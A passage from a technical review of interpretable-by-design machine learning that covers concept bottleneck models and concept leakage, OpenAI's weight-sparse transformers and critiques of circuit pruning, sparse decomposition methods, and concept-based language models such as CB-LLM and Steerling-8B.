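The same problem affects what may be the best recent evidence against Rudin. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that the foundation model TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost, the strongest boosted-tree method, on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting defaults and on 6 of 7 for predicting the size of losses. Rudin wrote in 2025 that neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems, and default is a noisy outcome in the field where Hoadley saw no benefit from complexity. Such consistent wins are unlikely to be chance,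 but they don't show the size of the advantage, which could still be too small to justify an opaque model for loan decisions.

TabPFN is much harder to read than an additive model. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), which its authors believe is the first study of the model's internal computations, found some interpretable structure in TabPFN's residual stream. A foundation model can also produce a transparent one. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, which reads a table and outputs all the curves of an additive model in one pass. Anyone can inspect these curves, which compute the prediction, though it is hard to follow how the network chose them.

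Transparent models therefore seem only slightly less accurate than boosted trees on tables, though the gap is probably somewhat larger with the newest foundation models. However, Bassan and colleagues proved that some explanations are hard to compute even for additive models.

### Comparing parts of an image with examples

Prototype networks such as ProtoPNet add up evidence from larger pieces of an image, because a curve for one pixel's brightness would not help identify a bird. A deep network turns the photograph into a grid of vectors, one for each region. The model compares these with its prototype vectors and records the highest similarity for each prototype. It then computes a weighted sum of these similarities. If a region matches a cardinal's crest with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 2, and another matches a cardinal's wing with a similarity of 0.4 and a weight of 1, the score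 for "cardinal" is 2.2.

The final sum is as readable as an additive model, but a deep network computes the similarities. The network may treat two patches as similar for reasons that nobody looking at them would guess, which helps explain why people's judgements of similarity barely agreed with ProtoTree's in the human tests. Prototypes have an advantage on tables, where a reader can compare the columns to see what a row and a prototype have in common. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025) describes ProtoGate, which classifies a row by its similarity to prototypes of each class.

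### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model uses named properties instead of similarity, and works in two steps, g and f:

image x → concepts ĉ = g(x) → label ŷ = f(ĉ)

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this design on two tasks. One was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. The other was to identify 200 species of bird using 112 attributes such as wing colour. They trained the models in three ways. An *independent* model learns its second step from the true concepts, and a *sequential* one learns it from the first step's estimates. A *joint* model learns both steps together by minimizing

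label error + λ × concept error

where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

| Model | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the training data. On the birds, the best bottleneck model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's. For both tasks, the bottleneck models had to be trained on data with concept labels, which can be expensive.

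Koh and colleagues also tried to recover the concepts after training, by fitting linear probes to the ordinary network. The probes got 9.3% of bird attributes wrong, compared with 3.1–3.4% for the bottleneck models. If designers know in advance which concepts they want, building them into the model seems to work better than recovering them after training.

The design's main attraction is that a person can correct a concept and get a new prediction. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the model's concept estimates with the true values. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, a large improvement required correcting several groups of attributes. The simulated expert made no mistakes, which may be why later experiments with real users found smaller gains.

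Concepts also made the models less dependent on irrelevant details. When each species appeared on one kind of background in training and a different kind in testing, the ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint model.

When the researchers gave the concepts too little weight in a joint model for the x-rays, inserting the true concepts made its predictions slightly worse. The model's second step had apparently learned to use information in the concept scores other than their stated meaning.

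### Hidden information in concept scores

Researchers call this *leakage*. Suppose two species have black wings, and a model always scores "black wings" at 0.91 for the first and 0.97 for the second. A person reading either score learns only that the wings are black, but the model's second step can use the difference to identify the species.

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measure leakage for each concept as

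leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

where I(ĉ, y) is the information that the predicted concept carries about the label, I(c, y) is the information that the true concept carries, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. If the two species are equally common, H(y) is 1 bit. The true concept is the same for both, so it carries 0 bits, while the score carries 1. The leakage is therefore 1, its maximum.

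A simple remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1, which turns *soft* concepts into *hard* ones. Alshami and colleagues compared three hard-concept models and three soft-concept models with an ordinary network on three image datasets.

| Dataset | Hard concepts | Soft concepts | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

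Hard concepts leaked almost no information, and they barely reduced accuracy on the bird images. They were nearly useless on PartImageNet because that dataset has only 40 concepts, all of them parts of objects, for 158 classes. Even a classifier given the true concepts reached only about 12% accuracy there.

The soft models' accuracy on PartImageNet is therefore suspicious. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as any accuracy a model has above the best achievable from the true concepts. By that definition, leakage accounts for about 59 percentage points of the plain soft model's 71% accuracy. The model's concept accuracy was 99%, so someone who checked only the concepts and the final answers would have found nothing wrong.

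High accuracy with hundreds of concepts is weak evidence that the meanings of the concepts matter. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) considers classes that a linear rule can separate using the d numbers in which a network encodes each image. It proves that random, meaningless "concepts" very probably keep the classes separable once there are enough of them relative to d. The paper proposes replacing the single bottleneck with a tree of smaller decisions, each with its own few concepts. With m decisions, the model would need about m times as many random concepts to keep the classes separable.

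A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and only 0.002 for an energy-based version. But the energy-based model predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so there is little need for the concepts to carry hidden information.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly by shuffling the concepts to destroy their meaning. A model that relies on this meaning should then do no better than chance (10% on a dataset with ten classes). The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but an older design that takes its concepts from a general-purpose image model leaked strongly.

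Some researchers doubt that eliminating leakage should be the goal. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that forcing some models to use only the concepts can greatly reduce their accuracy. If the list of concepts is incomplete, as on PartImageNet, a model must either leak or do badly. A user who wants only good predictions may reasonably prefer leakage. But the user may then wrongly trust the displayed concepts as the reasons for a prediction, or correct a concept and get a worse answer.

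A bottleneck without leakage can still get its concepts from the wrong evidence. Alshami and colleagues used an attribution method to estimate which pixels each concept score depended on. Only about 40% of the positive attribution fell on the right part of the bird, and about 5% on the right part of the object in Pascal-Part. Another attribution method gave about 65% for birds. A test with edited images doesn't depend on the choice of attribution method. When one attribute of a bird was swapped for another, the models detected the new attribute only 28–34% of the time, which is worse than chance. They had probably learned to recognize the species and list its usual attributes. Koh and colleagues' training labels gave every bird of a species the same attributes, which may have encouraged this shortcut.

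### From columns to pixels and words

The good results on tables depend on somebody having chosen meaningful columns before training. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs and about 11 billion possible pairs of inputs, and moving the camera slightly changes what each input shows. An additive model of the pixels would be inaccurate and unreadable. A concept bottleneck in effect turns the image into a small table of concept scores, but the deep network that fills in the table is as opaque as any other. The second step, which makes the prediction from those scores, is transparent only to the extent that each score measures the concept it is named after.

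Rudin's theory also gives no reason to expect simple models to do well on images. She classes vision and language as non-noisy problems, because a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair, and she accepts that neural networks dominate both. Her classification is convincing for labelled photographs but less so for language models. Many different words can follow the same passage, so next-word prediction is noisy by her own definition. Complex models are still far better at it than simple ones, probably because they train on enough text to learn intricate patterns despite the noise. Whether a simple model can compete therefore seems to depend on the amount of data and the complexity of the pattern as well as on noise.

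## Language models trained with mostly zero weights

A concept bottleneck needs a list of concepts, and nobody has one for a language model. In their 2025 paper on weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead restricted the model's connections and let it learn its own concepts during training. If each neuron has only a few connections, the model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons, and an analyst has fewer paths to trace. Their experiment is the most direct test so far in language models of premise 3, that architecture can reduce complexity.

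### Keeping only the largest weights

The models resemble GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and most have eight layers. They were trained on up to 35 billion tokens of Python code generated by larger models, including 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple and repetitive code.

After every training step, the program keeps a given share of the weights in each matrix, those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix contained only 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.05 and could keep half its weights, the last two would become zero. A zeroed weight can return if an update makes its absolute value larger than that of the smallest weight still in use. The share kept starts at 100% and falls steadily over the first half of training, ending at about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

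Jermyn and colleagues had little success removing connections at random before training. In the OpenAI models, training itself determines which ones survive.

Sparsity also lets designers widen a model without adding nonzero weights. This gives features more neurons to occupy, which should reduce the pressure towards superposition. At most points in the network, the OpenAI models also keep only the largest quarter of activations and set the rest to zero. They include one dense table, which adjusts the odds of each next token according to the token just before it. People can read this table directly, and it stores common token pairings so the sparse weights don't have to.

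### Measuring a circuit by its edges

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. Four of them show how varied the tasks are.

| Situation in the code | Choice |
|---|---|
| A string is open | Closing single quote or double quote |
| A variable was defined earlier as a set or as a string | `.add` or `+=` |
| A row ends in a flat or nested list | `]` or `]]` |
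| A line begins with `while True` or `return True` | Colon or new line |

For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task. They divided the model into *nodes*. A node is a neuron, one number inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one *channel* (a single entry) of the residual stream. An *edge* is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes.

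Their pruning method gives each node i a mask mᵢ, which is 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes. The node's activation xᵢ then becomes

mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)x̄ᵢ

where x̄ᵢ is the node's average activation over the training text. The program adjusts the masks to minimize

task loss + k × number of nodes kept

where k sets the penalty on size. Gradient-based training needs a slope to follow, and a mask that jumps from 0 to 1 has none, so the program substitutes the slope of a smooth curve. It then finds the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

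The researchers compared sparse and dense models that had the same loss on ordinary code. On average across the tasks, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense models' circuits. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The loss in capability that comes with smaller circuits depends on the size of the model. When Gao and colleagues fixed the total number of weights and set more of them to zero, circuits shrank but the model became less capable. When they fixed the number of nonzero weights and widened the model, circuits shrank and capability improved, because training had more positions in which to place the same number of nonzero weights and each neuron had fewer of them. Longer training was less helpful, since it lowered the loss on ordinary code but generally made the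 circuits larger.

### The circuit for closing a string

A small circuit can still be incomprehensible, so the researchers also worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose tasks whose circuits looked simple, so these are favourable cases.

The simplest closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. It uses an attention head, which computes a *query* for the current token and a *key* and a *value* for each token so far. The head attends most to tokens whose keys match the query, and copies their values to the current position. The circuit works as follows:

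1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for an opening quote of either kind.
2. A second neuron in that layer is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. Its query is effectively constant, so it attends to the opening quote.
4. The head copies the sign of the value to the end of the string, where it raises the probability of the matching quote.

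The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The researchers tested the claim about the constant query by fixing it at one value across all the training text. This raised the model's loss by less than a fifth as much as removing the query did.

Only 41 edges, including the 9 in the circuit, connect the two neurons and the attention channels to the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that an analyst could understand the circuit by following connections, without knowing the task in advance. That would remove a serious limitation of most circuit research, in which researchers must choose a behaviour before looking for its mechanism. But some nodes in the circuit don't have a single meaning across the whole training text, and this was one of their cleanest examples.

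### An error predicted from a circuit

The bracket circuit has to distinguish a flat list, which ends in one bracket, from a nested list, which ends in two. Each opening bracket activates a detector. An attention head in an early layer attends about equally to all the tokens so far, so it averages the detector's activations and writes the result to the residual stream as a measure of nesting depth. A later head promotes the double bracket only when this average is high enough.

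Suppose the detector outputs 1 for each opening bracket and 0 for anything else. Averaging these outputs is a poor way to count the brackets, because the average also depends on the length of the text.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 |

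The long nested list has the same average as the short flat one, so the model would be expected to close it with too few brackets. The stray bracket would be expected to make the model use too many. Gao and colleagues tried both, and the model made both mistakes. The unpruned model also made the long-list mistake, as did dense models of similar capability.

This is the paper's best evidence of real understanding, because the explanation predicted failures on inputs that weren't used to find it. It is weaker evidence that the dense models use the same circuit, because any mechanism that averages over the text would fail in the same way.

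The bracket circuit is also less tidy than the quote circuit. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the researchers left out further components with another 1,217 edges. They also removed some apparently redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They warn that doing this can hide superposition. The third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type, and another uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. The researchers doubt that anyone could easily trace either circuit without knowing the task.

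### Bridges to a dense model

Nearly all language models in practical use are dense, so sparse models would be more valuable if they helped explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues tried to do this by training a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model and connecting the two with *bridges*. There is a bridge before each attention and MLP layer, with an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into sparse-model activations and a decoder that converts them back.

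Two models could represent the same things but compute them differently, so the training includes hybrid runs as well as translation between the models. In one kind, the dense model processes the text up to some layer, the bridge translates its activations, and the sparse model finishes. In the other kind, the sparse model goes first. Either way, the final prediction should match the dense model's. With L possible crossing points there are 2ᴸ ways to mix the two models, so the researchers trained only on runs with a single crossing.

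A bridge resembles a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations. Because the sparse model's weights connect these latents from layer to layer, an analyst can also see how one latent affects another.

The researchers tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model. They gave it a string that opened with a double quote, found the channel in the sparse model that recorded the quote type, and changed it to the value for a single quote. When they used the bridge to apply this change to the dense model, the probability of a closing single quote rose steeply. A similar change made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, though the effect was smaller. These results from two hand-picked channels in one small model show that a bridge can transfer a meaningful change, but they don't establish whether the dense model has the same circuits.

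Gao and colleagues hope to build sparse models up to the capability of GPT-3 and use the circuits that recur in them as a guide to what to look for in frontier models. Their evidence that sparse models can serve as such a guide is indirect. They found that sparse and dense models predict mostly the same tokens poorly.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models with about 416 million weights, setting between none and 90% of them to zero, to predict steps in short formal proofs. The circuits of a dense model and a 75% sparse one shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. They appeared to share most of their attention heads, but this overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties between equally ranked heads at random. These models had no bridges between them, so the result isn't evidence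 against bridged models, but it does suggest that separately trained sparse models may be a poor guide to dense ones.

### What the zeros cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both in training and in use. Multiplying by zero takes no work, but modern chips get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the nonzero weights are scattered.

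On Nvidia's H100 chip, these block-multiplying units perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and all the other units together perform about 60 trillion. The slower units can skip the zeros, so in principle they should finish sooner once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. In practice, the researchers found that they finished sooner only below 1%, presumably because fetching scattered numbers also takes time.

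Training also requires computing an update for every weight, including those currently at zero, to decide which weights to keep, and the optimizer stores running averages for all of them. The researchers think better software could recover some of the lost efficiency. They do not expect unstructured sparsity to match the efficiency of dense networks even on specially designed chips, because routing each weight separately takes up space that could hold arithmetic units. They conclude that nobody will be able to train an interpretable frontier model this way.

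This loss of capability is much larger than the loss from using transparent models on tabular data. It may still be acceptable for a model built to be studied, or for a sparse model bridged to a dense one on a narrow subject such as deception, which is one of the uses Gao and colleagues suggest.

The interpretability gains are incomplete too. In the circuits for harder tasks, concepts are still spread across several nodes that also do other jobs, though less than in dense models. Some features also carry information in their strength, as the nesting-depth channel does, so an explanation must cover how strongly they activate as well as when. The researchers could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues reported the same limitation in the version for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, and Barez and colleagues still described it as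 a challenge in November 2026. Even if the method scaled, the circuit for a complex behaviour would be enormous at this level of detail, and the researchers accept that some behaviours may have no simple description.

### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuits

The 16-fold figure depends on the pruning method, which searches for any set of nodes that does the task, even if that set works differently from the full model. In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories and found sets that did work differently.

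The replication used three tasks: choosing the pronoun that matches a name, choosing a pronoun in a sentence with two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. The sparse models had clearly smaller circuits than the dense model on the first two tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less. Many of the circuits looked interpretable, but closer tests raised doubts about their faithfulness.

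One test used a nonsense task in which the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, a pattern no ordinary text would teach a model. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes, so the method does find real behaviour more easily. But it can also find a small, accurate circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have, so such a circuit is weak evidence that the model works that way.

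Some nodes played different roles in the pruned circuit than in the full model. One was negative for female names in the pruned circuit and positive for male names in the full model. Another detected questions only after pruning. In a third case, an attention head concentrated on the person's name in the full model but attended equally to every token after pruning. The pruned head still worked because the remaining value nodes barely activated on anything except names.

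The two-name task showed that a pruned circuit can be a poor guide to the full model's behaviour. In a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him". The pruning examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. These rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences, while the full model was right in 81% of those cases.

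One cause is normalization, which keeps activations at a standard size. Pruning removes most of the signal, and normalization then amplifies what is left, so a few nodes can produce an effect that originally took many. Holding normalization at the full model's level made the circuits much larger. This change improved predictions for same-gender sentences in a larger model but worsened them in a smaller one, so it is only a partial fix. Another possible fix is to ablate random or deliberately unhelpful subsets of the remaining nodes, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient arrangement.

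These results do not transfer directly to OpenAI's circuits. The replication replaced removed nodes with zeros instead of their average values because this gave smaller circuits. Its author later thought that averages might have been more faithful, and using them would have given a pronoun circuit of about 100 nodes. The bracket circuit also predicted errors in the full model, which would be unlikely if it were an artefact of pruning. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test called *causal scrubbing*, in which researchers replace supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other inputs instead of a fixed average.

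The critique is therefore about how researchers find circuits, and it leaves open whether training with sparse weights makes a model easier to understand. Answering that would require repeating the comparison between sparse and dense language models with a more faithful method of finding circuits.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, compared circuits in this way for image classifiers, with several improvements. The circuits had to reproduce the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, normalization could not amplify the surviving nodes beyond the full model's level, and all the circuits in a comparison had to match their models equally well. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained vision transformer, then retrained it to recover accuracy. On average, the dense model's circuits contained 15.0% of its nodes, and those of the four main pruned models contained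 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. Without the limit on normalization, the pruned models' circuits would have looked smaller.

The pruned models' circuits contained three to nine times fewer weights, but only because the models had fewer weights everywhere. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's figure, which also counts edges. But having fewer weights overall can't fully explain OpenAI's result, because the February replication counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two tasks. Zhang also removed weights after training, when the model had already learned to compute with all of them. A model that is sparse during training could learn a different solution, so Zhang's result is evidence against pruning as an easy route to interpretability more than against sparse training.

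### Describing single weights

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) avoids the pruning problem by ablating one weight at a time in an otherwise complete model. It examines whether a short description can identify all the places in ordinary training text where that weight matters.

For each weight, they set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model read the passages with the largest changes and wrote about 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". The researchers then removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and measured how much of the lost performance came back. They also did the reverse, restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply. The score was

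min(recovery, 1 − inverse recovery)

If a rule brings back 90% of the loss and its opposite brings back 20%, the score is the smaller of 0.9 and 0.8 (1 − 0.2), which is 0.8. A rule passed if it scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half the tokens. The limit on tokens excluded rules that succeeded by covering nearly every token.

The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose rules did reliably well over ten new samples of text.

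| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison because they come from the February replication and have the same architecture. The sparse model's share of reliably describable weights was about six times the dense model's. An earlier conference abstract of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reported 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the results for one new sample. Repeated testing lowered all the figures but widened the relative gap between sparse and dense models.

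Some descriptions were more specific than a neuron's label. One neuron in OpenAI's model responded to numbers, and its nine input weights had separate rules, including rules for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Weights with a large effect on the model's loss were the easiest to describe, and about a quarter of those in the sparse models passed the strictest test. Dense models have very few such weights, but the sparse models still did better when the researchers compared weights with effects of similar size.

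This is good evidence that sparse training itself changes a model, because it does not rely on learned masks. The explanation is far from complete, however, since about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model failed the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that most parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but they count the zeros, so a designer could raise that share just by adding more zeros.

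The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most depend only on one token or its neighbours, so they can't describe a condition such as "inside an open string". Some of the weights that failed may therefore have a clear role that such rules can't describe. Pass rates varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, though the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

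### Cheaper ways to add sparsity

Several teams have looked for ways to get sparse connections without paying to train a sparse model from scratch. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start with a finished dense model and approximate each weight matrix W as a product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. An analyst can score and ablate these units as they would neurons. The sparse product AB can't match W equally well on all inputs, so the fitting procedure favors accuracy on those the model commonly processes.

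Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small this way, then adjusted the remaining nonzero values with some further training. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they trained with sparse weights from the start. Both had about 27 million nonzero weights. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens of text, while the sparse training used 2.9 billion, more than 100 times as many. This comparison leaves out GPT-2's original training, but an existing model has already been trained.

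On two of four tasks, the two approaches produced circuits of broadly similar size. On the other two, ablating the sparse-trained model's circuits hardly reduced performance or even improved it, while ablating the decomposed model's circuits did reduce it. The models were much less sparse than OpenAI's, with about 32% of their weights nonzero, so the comparison is weak evidence about the extreme sparsity that produced the quote circuit. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one of its matrices. Like an SAE, the decomposition only approximates the original model and may miss something that model does.

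Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made attention sparse instead of the weights. They added a gate for each pair of tokens in each attention head, and trained an existing model to close as many gates as possible while keeping its loss near a target. In OLMo-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, only 0.44% of the connections between tokens stayed open, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. On the tasks they studied, circuits had up to 100 times fewer edges. Attribution graphs leave attention patterns unexplained, and sparse attention could help because each link between features then passes through fewer heads. But the neurons and their connections remain as dense as before.

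A third option is to limit how many neurons are active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active for any token. A language model's descriptions of the neurons were 86.6% accurate at identifying the passages that activated them, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to reach that loss. This penalty is much smaller than OpenAI's, but the text was far simpler.

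## Language models built from concepts, experts or simpler layers

Weight-sparse transformers have fewer connections, but an analyst still has to find out what each neuron stands for. Other designers fix the meaning of one layer before training, divide the model into specialised parts, or choose operations that are easier to analyse. Most report a much smaller loss of capability than OpenAI did for sparse weights, but they also leave more of the model unchanged.

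### A concept layer for classifying text

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) listed and labelled concepts automatically for a bottleneck design called CB-LLM. To classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative, they asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class and got 248. A separate model then scored how similar each concept was to each review. The researchers trained a language model with an added layer, one neuron per concept, to reproduce those scores. A sparse linear layer on top predicts the class, so each concept's contribution is its activation times a weight.

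The table compares these classifiers with an ordinary fine-tuned version of RoBERTa-base, a small language model.

| Texts | Concepts | CB-LLM | CB-LLM, corrected scores | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 208 | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 248 | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News stories | 216 | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 476 | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

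With corrected scores, the loss of capability almost disappears, but the correction is questionable. It sets a concept's training score to zero unless the concept belongs to the text's true class. For example, if "slow service" is listed as a concept for negative reviews, it scores zero in a positive review that complains about slow service. The neuron therefore learns partly whether the whole review is negative, which the model was supposed to infer from the concepts. This is concept leakage built into the labels, and it may explain some of the recovered accuracy.

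People rated CB-LLM's explanations about 1.5 times as highly as those of earlier designs. In one task, they judged whether a neuron's name fitted the texts that activated it most strongly. Those texts are unlikely to include mixed reviews, where the correction does the most damage.

Generating text is harder, because a few hundred concepts can't determine the next word. According to the survey of interpretable language models by Gao and colleagues, CB-LLM adds a second, unlabelled pathway for information the concepts don't capture, and uses adversarial training to remove information about the concepts from that pathway. *Concept Layers* (2025) objects that the design is still tied to particular tasks and has its bottleneck only at the last layer.

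### How Steerling-8B splits a score

The company Guide Labs applied a similar design to a general-purpose language model with eight billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It announced the model's release in February (*Steerling-8B*, 2026). In August, *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) called the model the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

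According to the technical report, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), an automated system labelled about 11 billion chunks of training text with 33,732 *known* concepts, such as "state elections". The model also learns 101,196 *discovered* concepts that have no labels in advance. A label records only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, so training combines the activations of its tokens:

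chunk probability = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

If a concept's activations on three tokens are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the chunk's probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1, or 0.6. Training pushes this towards 1 if the chunk has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't.

After the last transformer layer, the model splits its internal state h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the directions of the active known concepts, each multiplied by its activation, and u is the same for the discovered concepts. The *residual* ε is whatever remains. Since the output layer is linear, the score for any possible token y splits in the same way:

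score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the list of output weights for that token. At most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts can be active for one token, so a reader has at most 160 contributions to look at, plus the residual.

In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The concepts that contribute most to part of the answer include "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". They describe the answer's subject and tone, but a reader learns little from them about how the model arrived at its advice.

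### How much passes through the concepts

Guide Labs measures the concepts' share of a score by adding up absolute values:

(|known| + |discovered|) / (|known| + |discovered| + |residual|)

On held-out text, the finished model averaged 87.6%, with the other 12.4% going to the residual. The 87.6% includes both known and discovered concepts, so it is only an upper limit on the share that passes through labeled concepts. It also does not reflect whether contributions cancel, as two invented cases show.

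| Known | Discovered | Residual | Score | Concepts' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 90% |
| 5 | −4 | 1 | 2 | 90% |

In the second case, the concepts nearly cancel and the residual supplies half of the final score, yet their share is still 90%.

The residual is defined as everything the concepts miss, so the three parts always add up to the original h, and the output layer receives the same numbers as it would without the split. Editing a concept's activation therefore changes the output only if the residual keeps its old value, because recalculating the residual would cancel the edit. In this respect the design resembles an SAE with an error term, although Steerling learned its concepts and other weights together. Training also randomly dropped parts of the residual, which encouraged the model to use the concepts.

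Some evidence suggests that it does use them. In its February announcement, Guide Labs reported that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when the company trained models of about one billion parameters without a residual, they did much worse. Their accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of completing passages, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual and 25% for guessing. Because of this loss in capability, the company kept a residual in the final model. An earlier version of the design had no residual, and *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described that version as having almost no downside.

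Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, propose the stricter requirement that fixing a model's concepts should fix its output. If a model calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the background should make no difference. Steerling doesn't meet this requirement, because the residual can change the output while every concept stays the same. Barbiero and colleagues argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from poor design, and report that their language models match opaque ones. Guide Labs' experience at one billion parameters suggests that the trade-off is harder to avoid than they argue.

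### The claim that both improve with scale

Guide Labs claims that capability and interpretability improve together as models grow. To test this, it trained models with and without the concept module, using both ordinary transformers and diffusion models that fill in masked tokens in blocks. The versions with the module had a slightly higher loss, and the gap did not grow with compute.

These baselines are sensible but much smaller than Steerling. The largest paired runs used about 10²⁰ operations for ordinary models and 3 × 10²⁰ for models with concepts, while Steerling used 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times the larger figure. Measuring how much using concepts reduces capability at that scale would require training an ordinary model of the same size on the same data. Steerling's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 Guide Labs had predicted from the small models. Guide Labs also warns that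 the concept module makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, which distorts their results.

The company compared Steerling with other open models instead. The averages below separate its two mathematics benchmarks from the other five.

| Model | Compute relative to Steerling | Five other tests | Mathematics | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 61.8 | 26.2 | 51.6 |
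| LLaMA 2 7B | About 2 | 64.0 | 8.7 | 48.2 |
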